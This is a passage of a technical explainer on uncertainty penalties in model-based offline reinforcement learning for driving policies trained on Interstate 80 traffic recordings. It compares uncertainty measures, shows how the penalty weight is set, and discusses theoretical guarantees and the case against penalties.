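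Those results may not carry over to traffic, where a high predicted variance would often mean only that other drivers are unpredictable. Researchers don't agree on what the measure captures. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest predicted standard deviation to measure epistemic uncertainty, partly because it is easy to implement. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), earlier researchers have variously interpreted such penalties as aleatoric, epistemic or both. MPUR's model predicts a next state without a variance, so it would need an additional output to use this measure.

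The two sources can also go into one number. The variance of the whole ensemble's prediction is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where μ̄ is the average of the μ_i. The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic, so a builder can keep the second and drop the first.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IPD*, compare the models' whole predicted distributions. For each pair of models, they form an intermediate Gaussian distribution and measure the KL divergence of each model's prediction from it. They chose this construction because the more usual comparison, between one model and the mixture of all of them, has no closed formula. For one output, if two models predict the same variance σ² and averages that differ by Δ, the result is

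$$\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2}.$$

If the two models' predictions differ by 1 metre, the score is 0.125 when both models' predicted errors are about 1 metre, but 12.5 when they are 10 centimetres. This suits traffic in principle, since disagreement counts for less where the models already predict a wide range of outcomes. However, the score depends on the predicted variances, which may be wrong where data are missing. Qin and colleagues discard simulated steps whose score is above a threshold, so they don't need its gradient.

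### Counts, Gaussian processes and familiarity

For an environment with a small, finite set of states, the simplest measure is the number of times the recordings contain a given state and action. It comes with a guarantee. If an action was tried n times in a state, each time independently, the observed frequency of an outcome lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.14 after 100 visits and 0.014 after 10,000. After one visit it is greater than 1, so the guarantee is empty. In continuous states the count is almost always 0 or 1, which makes it useless for images of traffic.

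A Gaussian process extends the idea to continuous inputs by letting nearby data points count too. With one noise-free data point and a common choice of similarity function, its variance at distance r from that point is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and almost exactly 1 at distance 3. If the true dynamics are as smooth as the chosen function assumes, the error provably stays within a known multiple of the standard deviation. The number of operations in the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points, reaching about 8 × 10¹⁸ for the two million transitions from Interstate 80. Faster approximations exist, but distances between raw images would still be a poor guide to how similar two traffic situations are.

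Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, try to build something like a count into a neural network. Their world models describe a state by a set of categories, and they train the network to output an amount of evidence S with each prediction. The model's doubt is W/(W + S), where W is a constant. With W = 2, the doubt is 1 when S = 0, 0.2 when S = 8 and 0.01 when S = 198. An added training loss pulls the evidence towards zero, while training on recorded transitions raises it. They prove that if every state-action pair has its own entry, a pair with no recorded transitions gets a doubt of 1. In a network, all pairs share weights, so the proof doesn't apply and only experiments support the method there. The method also needs categorical states, which MPUR's model doesn't have.

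Density and reconstruction scores measure how closely an input resembles the recordings, without using the dynamics model. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from corrupted data, on the recorded actions in each state. To score a new action, the method adds noise to it, uses the network to remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original. This distance is larger for unfamiliar actions because the network restores them less accurately than familiar ones. A second network scores states in the same way.

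An unfamiliar action may be a good one, and the dynamics model may predict its outcome correctly. Wang and colleagues compared penalising every unfamiliar action with a selective method. The selective method penalised an unfamiliar action only if its predicted outcome was also unfamiliar or was worse than a familiar action's, and gave the other unfamiliar actions a bonus. It scored higher on all nine of their simulated walking and running datasets. The largest gain was from 58.8 to 63.0, and several gains were within the variation between runs.

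The measures differ in cost and in how well they suit training by gradient descent:

| Measure | High when | Extra cost | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance across dropout masks | Copies of one model disagree | K runs per step, no extra training | Yes |
| Variance of ensemble averages | Separately trained models disagree | N models to train and run | Yes |
| Largest pairwise difference | Two models are far apart | N models to train and run | Only through those two |
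| Predicted variance | The model expects large errors, including random ones | One more output per predicted quantity | Yes |
| Divergence between distributions | Models disagree by more than their predicted noise | An ensemble and pairwise calculations | Yes |
| Visit count | The recordings contain few visits | Very low | No |
| Gaussian process variance | Few recorded inputs lie nearby | Very high for large datasets | Yes |
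| Reconstruction error | The input is unlike the recordings | A separate model to train | Yes, unless used as a cut-off |

### Comparing measures on the same predictions

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) computed six uncertainty measures from the same ensembles and checked how well each tracked the true prediction error. They used recorded data from simulated robots, including the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

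In their first test, they trained models on data from one policy and evaluated them on data from another. The second was a direct test of model exploitation. They trained policies in the model without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the resulting states and actions in the true simulator. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a measure ranks the predictions in the same order as their errors and 0 means no relation.

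| Measure | New data, HalfCheetah | New data, Hopper | Exploited model, HalfCheetah | Exploited model, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
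| KL divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The top four measures are close together. The last two depend heavily on the shape of the predicted distributions, and they did badly in most of the tests. Lu and colleagues didn't test Qin and colleagues' divergence, which has a different formula, but it also depends on predicted variances, so it needs a similar check before use.

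The fall on HalfCheetah from 0.82 to 0.61 matters more for this safeguard than the differences between the top four measures. All four were clearly worse at ranking errors that a policy had found by exploiting the model, which the penalty has to catch.

A measure that takes a maximum over the models tends to grow as the ensemble does, because more models bring more extreme values, so anyone who adds models has to choose the penalty weight again. The ensemble's standard deviation and variance changed least with the number of models. Lu and colleagues ran an automatic search over the measure and other settings for 12 datasets, and it selected one of these two measures nine times and the largest predicted variance three times.

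These comparisons leave gaps for someone building a driving system. They used deterministic simulators and ensemble measures that included the predicted variance, so the results don't show whether the epistemic part alone would do better. They also didn't test dropout.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well each measure detects wrong predictions and, separately, unfamiliar inputs. The score is the probability that a measure ranks a case it should detect above an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting the largest tenth of prediction errors, but 0.79 at detecting the tenth of inputs furthest from the training data. The ensemble's models sometimes agreed on inputs far from the data, and sometimes the predictions they agreed on were accurate.

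Wang and colleagues compared four scores on a one-dimensional navigation task, mapping each over every combination of position (−10 to 10) and step (−1 to 1). Their diffusion score separated familiar from unfamiliar combinations well. Reconstruction with an older type of network came second, while an ensemble and dropout often gave low scores to unfamiliar combinations. But the test only measured how well the scores detected unfamiliar inputs. If the next position is simply the old position plus the step, a model could predict it correctly even far outside the training data, and low uncertainty there would not be a mistake.

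### Newer comparisons that include dropout

Wen and colleagues tested seventeen measures on four existing world models, including dropout with 20 runs per prediction. In one test, they started simulated rollouts from real states and replaced the actions with random ones. They then divided each measure's value under random actions by its value under the original actions, so 1 means no response. These are the results for a simulated two-legged walker:

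| World model | Dropout | Ensemble | Entropy of the prediction | Wen and colleagues' doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| R2-Dreamer | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 3.11 |
| EMERALD | 0.05 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 3.13 |
| OC-STORM | 4.37 | 4.18 | 2.74 | 5.62 |

Random actions should raise the disagreement measured with dropout. The rise was sometimes strong, but in one case disagreement fell to a twentieth of its normal value. In two other tasks, balancing a pendulum and playing an open-world game, it never rose above 1.07 times its normal value on any of the four models. Dropout worked in MPUR's architecture, but a builder can't assume it will work in a new one.

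Wen and colleagues' measure did best throughout, but they also designed the test. A ratio can mislead, because a measure that reliably rises from 100 to 104 scores only 1.04 but may still separate the two cases perfectly. Random actions also don't always produce wrong predictions.

A measure that grows with every step can look accurate in this kind of test without distinguishing good predictions from bad ones. In another experiment, they simulated 15 steps from each of 480 real states, removed the 20% of steps that a measure rated worst, and checked how much the average error of the rest fell. Later steps have larger errors, so removing the latest steps worked as well as using either entropy or their own measure. When they compared only steps at the same depth, using entropy had almost no benefit on two of three tasks, while their measure still reduced the error by up to 23%.

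Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared two measures of uncertainty, an ensemble and dropout, in a world model of a four-legged robot. Their ensemble needed less computation than five full models because its five small output networks shared one recurrent network. While training the world model, they cut off a rollout when its uncertainty passed a threshold, set to the uncertainty at the second predicted step after a warm-up period. Every rollout ran for at least four steps.

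As training went on with the ensemble, uncertainty fell and the rollouts grew longer. With dropout, the rollouts stayed at the minimum of four steps at rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and grew only at 0.8. On the same data, the measured threshold was 0.083 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.179 at 0.4 and 0.385 at 0.8. The spread between dropout masks therefore depends on the dropout rate, which the builder chooses, as well as on the amount of data.

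MPUR used a dropout rate of 0.1, one of the rates that failed here, but its requirement is weaker. Zymla and colleagues needed uncertainty to fall during training, whereas MPUR compares actions within one trained model and only needs unfamiliar actions to have higher uncertainty.

### Which measure to use

Dropout is the easiest choice for a system like MPUR, which has large image states and a single dynamics model. It needs no extra models, provides a gradient and works directly with a latent variable. But it has performed poorly enough in other architectures that a builder should test its uncertainty estimates before using them to train a policy.

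An ensemble has the better evidence behind it and is the natural default when memory allows several models or several output networks on a shared base. For traffic, the best version is the variance of the models' mean predictions, because it leaves out other drivers' randomness and doesn't grow systematically with the number of models. However, *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that ensemble disagreement in one common type of image-based world model doesn't reliably reflect the error that builds up over long rollouts.

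Predicted variance takes little compute and is a reasonable option if the environment is nearly deterministic and the model already outputs a variance. Counts and Gaussian processes are worth using, despite their restrictions, when the state is small and a proven error bound is needed. A reconstruction score is most useful alongside a disagreement measure, since it can flag inputs far from the data on which all the models agree but are wrong. None of these measures directly detects danger, so the policy cost must still penalise crashes. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) reports a correlation below 0.15 between ensemble disagreement and closeness to a collision in a simulated navigation task.

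Before training a policy, a builder could use the recordings to test each candidate measure. The builder would train the dynamics model without the most congested of the three Interstate 80 segments, run it on that segment with the drivers' recorded actions, and check whether the measure ranks the predictions by their actual error. The builder should make this comparison separately at each rollout step, so that a measure doesn't score well just because it grows with depth, and should average the error over several draws of z, because a single draw can miss the recorded outcome by predicting a different plausible one.

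## Adding the uncertainty cost to the objective and setting its weight

MPUR trains the policy to minimise the policy cost C plus a weighted uncertainty cost U, summed over a rollout of T steps:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[C(\hat s_{t+i})+\lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\Big]$$

Here ψ stands for the policy's parameters, ŝ_{t+i} for the state predicted i steps after the last recorded one, and λ for the penalty weight. One round of training goes like this:

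1. Draw 20 consecutive recorded states from the training set as the starting history.
2. Give the history to the policy, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the two action numbers. Compute the action as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number, so that the gradient can reach both.
3. Draw z from the prior and let the dynamics model predict the next state. Compute C from the prediction, and U from K runs of the model with different dropout masks.
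4. Add the predicted state to the history, drop the oldest state, and return to step 2 until the rollout has T steps.
5. Add up the costs, compute the gradient back through all T steps, and change the policy's parameters to lower the total.

The dynamics model's weights stay fixed while the policy trains. If they could change too, training could lower the objective without improving the driving, either by making the model predict empty roads or by making its dropout copies agree.

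### Putting the uncertainty on a common scale

Raw U has no natural unit, and it tends to grow along a rollout as the model's errors build up. Henaff and colleagues therefore measure its mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i over the training set, separately for each rollout step i, and replace U with

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{U-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

In the three-copy example, U was 0.013 for the familiar action and 0.91 for the swerve. Suppose the mean of U at this step is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The familiar action is below the mean, so its uncertainty cost is 0. The swerve's uncertainty cost is (0.91 − 0.02)/0.01, or about 89. Henaff and colleagues use λ = 0.5 for every MPUR policy, which reduces the swerve's cost to about 44.5. The policy cost is at most 1.2 per step, so no reduction in policy cost at that step could offset the swerve's uncertainty cost.

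The scaling also makes λ easier to interpret. At λ = 0.5, a state whose uncertainty is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean receives a penalty of 1.2, the same as the worst possible driving at that step. A builder can therefore choose deliberately how heavily to weigh uncertainty against driving quality, which would be hard with raw variances of pixel values.

Using a separate mean for each step keeps the penalty from growing just because the rollout is long. If the mean were 0.10 at step 20, a U of 0.10 would add no penalty there, but it would add a penalty of 8 at the first step of the example. Setting negative values to zero avoids rewarding the policy for seeking out the most predictable traffic, so only the policy cost guides it within the normal range of uncertainty.

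The mean and standard deviation come from the model's training data, where its uncertainty may be unusually low. Ordinary traffic outside that data could then look abnormal, so held-out recordings are probably a better reference. A few recorded states with extreme uncertainty can also distort the standard deviation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* found long tails of this kind in most of the simulated robot datasets it examined. It sets its uncertainty threshold by quantile, for example at the level that 99% of recorded states stay below, and a builder could scale a penalty the same way.

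### A policy cost that rewarded slowing down

The policy cost has two parts:

$$C=C_{\text{proximity}}+0.2\,C_{\text{lane}}$$

To compute the proximity cost, Henaff and colleagues multiply the predicted image's channel for neighbouring vehicles by a mask one lane wide, whose length grows with the car's speed, and take the largest value. They compute the lane cost the same way, using the channel for lane markings and a mask the size of the car. Both operations are differentiable. They also train a network to predict the two costs from the model's predicted states, with each output limited to between 0 and 1. The smaller weight on the lane cost gives priority to avoiding other cars.

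Because the mask depends on speed, the policy can lower its cost without moving away from other cars. Suppose another car is 15 metres ahead and the mask reaches 20 metres. If the policy slows the car until the mask reaches only 12 metres, the proximity cost falls to zero even if the gap is still 15 metres. Policies trained this way sometimes slowed excessively and sped up only when another car came close.

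Henaff and colleagues fixed this by cutting the gradient from the cost to the predicted position and velocity. Training then treats the length of the mask as given, so the policy no longer gains by slowing down to shorten the mask. The gradient through the predicted image remains, so the policy can still learn to brake or steer, since doing so changes where the neighbours appear in the image.

The uncertainty cost could not have solved this problem. The Interstate 80 recordings include congested traffic, so the model was trained on slow driving and U is probably low there. Penalising states that lack training data does not fix flaws in the policy cost, so a builder has to look for those separately.

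### Replacing the policy cost with demonstrations

MPER, the companion method, needs no hand-written policy cost. Henaff and colleagues get to it by noting that the distance between the predicted state and the recorded one could itself serve as U, since the model should be confident near a recorded trajectory. If the recorded driver is an expert, staying close also satisfies the policy cost. They therefore set both costs to half the distance, which gives

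$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert\hat s_{t+i}-s_{t+i}\rVert_2 .$$

This has no penalty weight to choose, but it penalises every departure from what the driver did on that occasion, including a different lane change that would have been just as good and just as similar to the model's training data.

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, relax that requirement. Their method, MILO, compares the policy's overall distribution of states and actions with the expert's, and keeps a separate uncertainty penalty. It uses a small set of expert state-action pairs and a large set of transitions from a policy that may be much worse. The practical version works as follows:

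1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the large dataset, each from a different random start.
2. Set the penalty b(s, a) to the largest difference between any two models' predictions.
3. Roll out the current policy in the learned model, and find the function f that best separates the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. It gives high values where the policy goes more often than the expert.
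4. Update the policy to lower f + b in the model, while also lowering its ordinary behaviour-cloning loss on the expert pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

In one formula, with ℓ for the cloning loss and α for its weight, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{f}\ \mathbb E_{\text{model},\pi}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[f(s,a)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\ell(a,s,\pi)\big].$$

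Chang and colleagues choose a family of functions for which step 3 has an exact solution, so they don't need to train a separate network to find f. The cloning term narrows the search to policies that agree with the expert on the expert's own states. If the expert is deterministic, this restriction doesn't rule out the expert's policy.

MILO suits a builder who has a few good demonstrations and a lot of mediocre data. The Interstate 80 recordings aren't divided that way, so someone would first have to pick out the good drivers. MPUR avoids that work but needs a policy cost that captures good driving.

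DRIL (disagreement-regularised imitation learning; Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2019) measures disagreement among an ensemble of cloned policies instead of dynamics models. This disagreement indicates where the demonstrations leave the right action unclear, which may differ from where a dynamics model is wrong. Chang and colleagues list DRIL as a method that interacts with the real environment, so it doesn't directly replace MPUR when only recordings are available.

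### Stopping the rollout instead of charging for it

A builder can also forbid uncertain states outright. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOReL-style methods as building a pessimistic version of the environment that discourages the policy from leaving known regions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this idea with a graded penalty:

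$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\begin{cases}\beta\,u(s,a) & \text{in the trusted region}\\ V_{\max} & \text{outside it}\end{cases}$$

V_max is large enough to cover the whole range of possible future returns, so leaving the trusted region is never worthwhile in the model. The rollout ends when the policy leaves, so it incurs this penalty at most once.

A hard stop has an advantage where uncertainty estimates are poor far from the data, because it depends only on whether the estimate crosses the threshold, not on how far. But an action just inside the threshold gets a small penalty and one just outside gets a very large one, so the builder has to place the threshold well. The jump also gives no useful gradient. This matters little to methods that learn from the total return of sampled rollouts, but MPUR needs the gradient to determine which small change in steering would reduce the penalty.

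### When the learner can collect new data

The sign of the uncertainty term depends on whether the policy can act in the real environment during training. *MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) trains a learner that sees only the states an expert visited, not the actions. In each round, the learner runs its current policy in the real environment, adds the results to its data and refits its model. Its cost in the model is f − b, where f is the penalty for differing from the expert and b is the uncertainty term. MILO's cost is f + b. Subtracting b lowers the cost of uncertain states and cancels the penalty for differing from the expert there, so the policy visits them. The new data improve the model, b shrinks, and the policy goes back to imitating the expert.

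With fixed recordings, the same sign would send the policy towards the model's errors, with no new data to correct them.

Penalising uncertainty can be a better choice than seeking it, even with access to the real environment. Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* that an imitator has little need to explore because the demonstrations already show where it should end up. They penalise uncertainty while continuing to collect data, and report faster and more stable learning on simulated manipulation tasks from camera images.

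The two papers solve different problems. Kidambi and colleagues prove that learning without the expert's actions can need exponentially more data than learning with them, so systematic exploration is more valuable when those actions are missing. For a car that could collect data on a real motorway, the risk of exploring matters more than either point and favours penalising uncertainty.

### What the penalty can guarantee

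The penalty is mathematically justified because the penalised cost in the model is an upper bound on the true cost if the penalty is at least as large as the harm that the model's errors can do.

Suppose a drive lasts H steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let V(s) be the expected cost of the remaining steps if the policy continues from state s in the real environment. Now imagine a series of hybrid drives. Drive k uses the dynamics model for its first k steps and the real environment for the rest. Drive 0 is therefore entirely real, and drive H is entirely simulated. Drives k − 1 and k differ only in whether the real environment or the model supplies the next state at step k. The difference in their expected cost is the average V after the model's transition minus the average V after the real one. Adding up all H differences gives

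$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\text{model},\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\,V(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\,V(s')\Big),$$

where J is the true expected cost, Ĵ the cost in the model, P the real dynamics and P̂ the model's. If b(s, a) is at least the size of the bracket for every state and action, it follows that

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\text{model},\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[c(s_t,a_t)+b(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

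Training minimises the right-hand side. A policy that performs well in the penalised model must then also perform well in reality, because the penalty for exploiting a model error is at least as large as the apparent gain.

The same inequality also bounds the learned policy's true cost relative to the expert's. Let B be the total penalty that the expert's policy would collect in the model. Training picks the policy with the lowest penalised cost, which is no higher than the expert's. The expert's cost in the model exceeds its true cost by at most B, and its penalty adds another B. The learned policy's true cost is therefore at most the expert's true cost plus 2B. This bound depends only on uncertainty along the expert's path, so the recordings have to cover what a good driver would do but need to include little bad driving.

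### How large the guarantee is in numbers

MILO assumes that a known quantity σ(s, a) limits the total difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state. For example, if a neighbour really brakes with probability 0.30 and the model predicts 0.25, the probabilities of braking and not braking are each off by 0.05, so the total difference is 0.10. The remaining cost is at most H, so a penalty of H times σ is large enough. Chang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

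$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\text{expert})\ \le\ 8H^2\,\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\min(\sigma,1)\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_e}},$$

where n_e is the number of expert state-action pairs and |𝓕| is the number of functions that f can be chosen from. The theorem also assumes that the true cost is among those functions and the expert's policy among the candidate policies.

With H = 100 and an average σ of 0.001 on the states the expert visits, which would require a very accurate model, the model term is 8 × 100² × 0.001 = 80. The total cost of a drive can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees very little. Reducing the term to 5 would require an average σ of about 0.00006. Over 10 steps, an average σ of 0.001 would give a term of 0.8 against a maximum total cost of 10, which is a more useful bound.

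The expert term is much smaller. With 10,000 expert pairs, 1,000 possible functions and δ = 0.05, it is about 4.6. This term grows in proportion to H, whereas the corresponding bound for behaviour cloning grows with H². MILO moves the quadratic growth into the term that depends on the large, easily collected dataset. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, that term is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many transitions. Chang and colleagues note that any method using expert data alone suffers from covariate shift in the worst case. The improvement therefore depends on the extra data.

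Kolev and colleagues use a version of the hybrid-drive argument, known as the simulation lemma, and get a smaller constant. They discount each later step by a factor γ. With γ = 0.99 (an effective length of about 100 steps), an average difference of 0.001 adds about 5 to the bound on lost return. But they average over the states that the learned policy visits in the model, where the error can be far larger than on the expert's states unless a penalty keeps the policy away from uncertain regions.

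Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *WOMBET*, replace the factor H with one that depends on how sharply the future return changes between nearby states. Suppose that moving the car by one metre changes the expected return from the remaining steps by at most L. If the model's prediction is wrong by at most u metres, the resulting error is at most L × u, so any penalty weight λ ≥ L is large enough. For random outcomes, they measure u with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Written for rewards, their result is

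$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\text{model},\pi}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big]\qquad\text{for }\lambda\ge L.$$

One identity in their proof has its sign reversed, but the bound still holds because the proof limits the error in both directions.

This result implies that λ should depend on L. If L is 0.3 per metre and the prediction may be 2 metres off, the penalty must be at least 0.6. L is small on an empty road but may be very large close to another car, where a few centimetres can determine whether there is a crash. A λ large enough to satisfy the condition there would make the policy far too cautious everywhere else.

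Both guarantees require an uncertainty measure that is an upper bound on the model's error at every state and action. Kim and Sreenath's method and the practical version of Chang and colleagues' method both use ensemble disagreement, which can miss errors that all the ensemble's models share. MPUR's scaled penalty can't meet the requirement in general, because it is zero whenever uncertainty is below the mean, and the model still makes some errors there. The theory therefore supports the form of MPUR's objective but doesn't establish how safe a policy trained with it is.

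### Too small and too large a weight

If λ is too small, the policy exploits the model by taking actions with low predicted cost but high uncertainty. A λ that is too large makes the policy avoid actions that are necessary but rare. Suppose that emergency braking takes five steps, each with uncertainty 2 standard deviations above the mean. At λ = 0.5, the uncertainty cost of braking is 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 5. If braking would avoid three steps at the maximum policy cost of 1.2, it reduces the policy cost by only 3.6, so training favours the collision. At λ = 0.1, the uncertainty cost is only 1, so the policy brakes.

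*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) shows the effects of low and high weights in a process-control experiment. The controller learned to start up a simulated chemical reactor from 100 recorded start-ups. It uses a Gaussian process to predict each action's return μ and the uncertainty σ of that prediction, then picks the action with the highest μ − κσ, after a small penalty for abrupt changes. It looks only one decision ahead and has no rollouts, but κ plays the same role as λ. With κ = 0, 13 of 15 start-ups failed, and with κ = 3 none did. With a second version of the Gaussian process, the controller also needed κ of at least 3 to stay within the range of the data once the reactor had settled, but it then held the temperature 2 degrees away from its target.

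The size of a penalty means little except in relation to the cost it competes against. The reactor controller's predecessor used a reconstruction error as its penalty. At one recorded state, Chan and colleagues found that this penalty varied by 0.024 across the possible actions, while the predicted return varied by 247. Even this small variation mattered, because it determined which action was chosen when predicted returns were almost equal, and 4 of 15 start-ups failed without the penalty. The κσ term, by comparison, ranged from 32 to 1,411.

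κ can be read as a confidence level only for a single action. If the Gaussian process is well calibrated, that action's true expected return is above μ − 3σ with probability 99.87%. But the controller compares several hundred actions and picks the one with the best score, which favours actions whose returns the model overestimates. If it compared 300 actions with independent errors, the chance that at least one was overestimated by more than 3σ would be about one in three. Errors for similar actions are related, so the real probability would differ, but the 99.87% still doesn't apply to the chosen action. Training a policy through a dynamics model involves the same kind of selection over many updates.

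A single weight may also not suit every future task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compared policies with different balances between predicted return and uncertainty. The most cautious policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the least cautious did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The paper therefore trains a pool of policies and learns which one to use while acting.

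Training one policy for each of several values of λ seems to give the same choice, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies have these costs:

| Policy | Policy cost | Uncertainty cost | Total at weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 10 | 10λ |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6λ |
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The middle policy beats the bold one only if λ is above 1.5, and the cautious one only if λ is below 0.67. It is therefore not the best choice at any λ, even though it is the only policy with both costs below 7. A builder could find such a policy by minimising the policy cost subject to a limit on uncertainty. Choosing from a pool of policies while acting requires real trials, which are unsafe for a car on a motorway.

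### Choosing the weight without live trials

Researchers commonly tune settings like λ by running the trained policy in the true environment. This is easy in a simulated benchmark but defeats the purpose when a bad policy could hurt someone. The training objective can't replace those trials because it changes with λ, so a lower total at one weight doesn't mean the policy is better than one trained at another.

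A builder with only recordings can still narrow the choice, first by checking the uncertainty measure. Chan and colleagues held back 5 of their 100 start-ups and found that the Gaussian process's 95% intervals contained 94% of the actual returns. Such a check can rule out a bad measure, but it covers only the kind of data in the logs, so passing it doesn't show that the measure is reliable elsewhere.

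The builder can then train policies at widely spaced weights, such as 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and roll each one out from recorded starting states held out from training. A weight is probably too small if the model is much more uncertain on these rollouts than on rollouts that use the recorded drivers' actions, especially if the predicted policy cost is also well below what those drivers achieved. A weight is probably too large if uncertainty stays in the normal range but the policy misses obvious ways to reduce the policy cost, such as braking.

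It also helps to evaluate every policy in dynamics models it was not trained in. Another model may not have the error that a policy learned to exploit, so a large rise in cost there is a warning that the policy relies on such an error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* suggests validating policies on the learned distribution of models as future work. But all these models share the gaps in the recordings, so a low cost in all of them is weaker evidence for a policy than a high cost in one is against it.

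Replaying recorded traffic gives a further check on a driving policy. Henaff and colleagues built an environment in which the policy controls one car and the others follow their recorded paths. The controlled car's position is computed from its actions without the learned dynamics model, so errors in that model can't cause a collision to be missed. The other cars don't react, which probably makes the task harder than real driving. A builder should choose λ on the validation trajectories and keep the test trajectories for the final policy. If several weights do about equally well, the largest is the safest choice as long as the policy still performs rare manoeuvres such as hard braking.

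### The case against any penalty

An uncertainty penalty discourages every unfamiliar action, even though some are better than anything in the recordings. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this with two slot machines. The recordings contain only the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second, so a strong enough penalty makes the policy always play the first.

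The alternative is to minimise average cost over all the models that fit the data, using a policy that remembers what has happened and adapts. Suppose the policy has 100 plays, tries the second machine for 10 and then stays with whichever machine is better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the policy wins 90 times on average instead of 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, the policy wins 46 times on average, a loss of only 4.

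The paper's full method, NEUBAY, applies this idea to simulated robots with an ensemble of 100 dynamics models. It picks one model at random for each rollout and trains a policy with memory. To test the effect of a penalty, the researchers subtracted λ times the ensemble disagreement from the predicted reward, after dividing the disagreement by its average in the dataset. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

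| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL data | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A strong penalty lowered the average in every group, and in the maze even the weakest penalty hurt performance badly. This is good evidence against adding a large penalty by default. But the comparison favours λ = 0, because the researchers kept the other settings that had worked best without a penalty.

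The averages also obscure large gains on some tasks. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one dataset for a one-legged hopping robot, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human demonstrations of handling a pen. Each task needed a different λ. Leading methods that do penalise or otherwise restrict unfamiliar actions also scored higher on average than NEUBAY, for example 83.6 against 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks. NEUBAY was weakest on medium-quality data with narrow coverage, where it ranked among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets.

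Recordings of competent motorway drivers seem closest to that last group, since they contain plenty of reasonable behaviour and very little else. The slot-machine argument also assumes that the policy can try an unfamiliar action, see the result and adjust. A car can't repeatedly try an unfamiliar swerve to find out whether it causes a crash. The researchers themselves say that builders can bring the penalty back where safety is critical.

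NEUBAY also uses uncertainty, ending a simulated rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the recorded data. It therefore differs from penalty methods in how it uses the uncertainty estimate, and a builder who drops the penalty still needs a good estimate.

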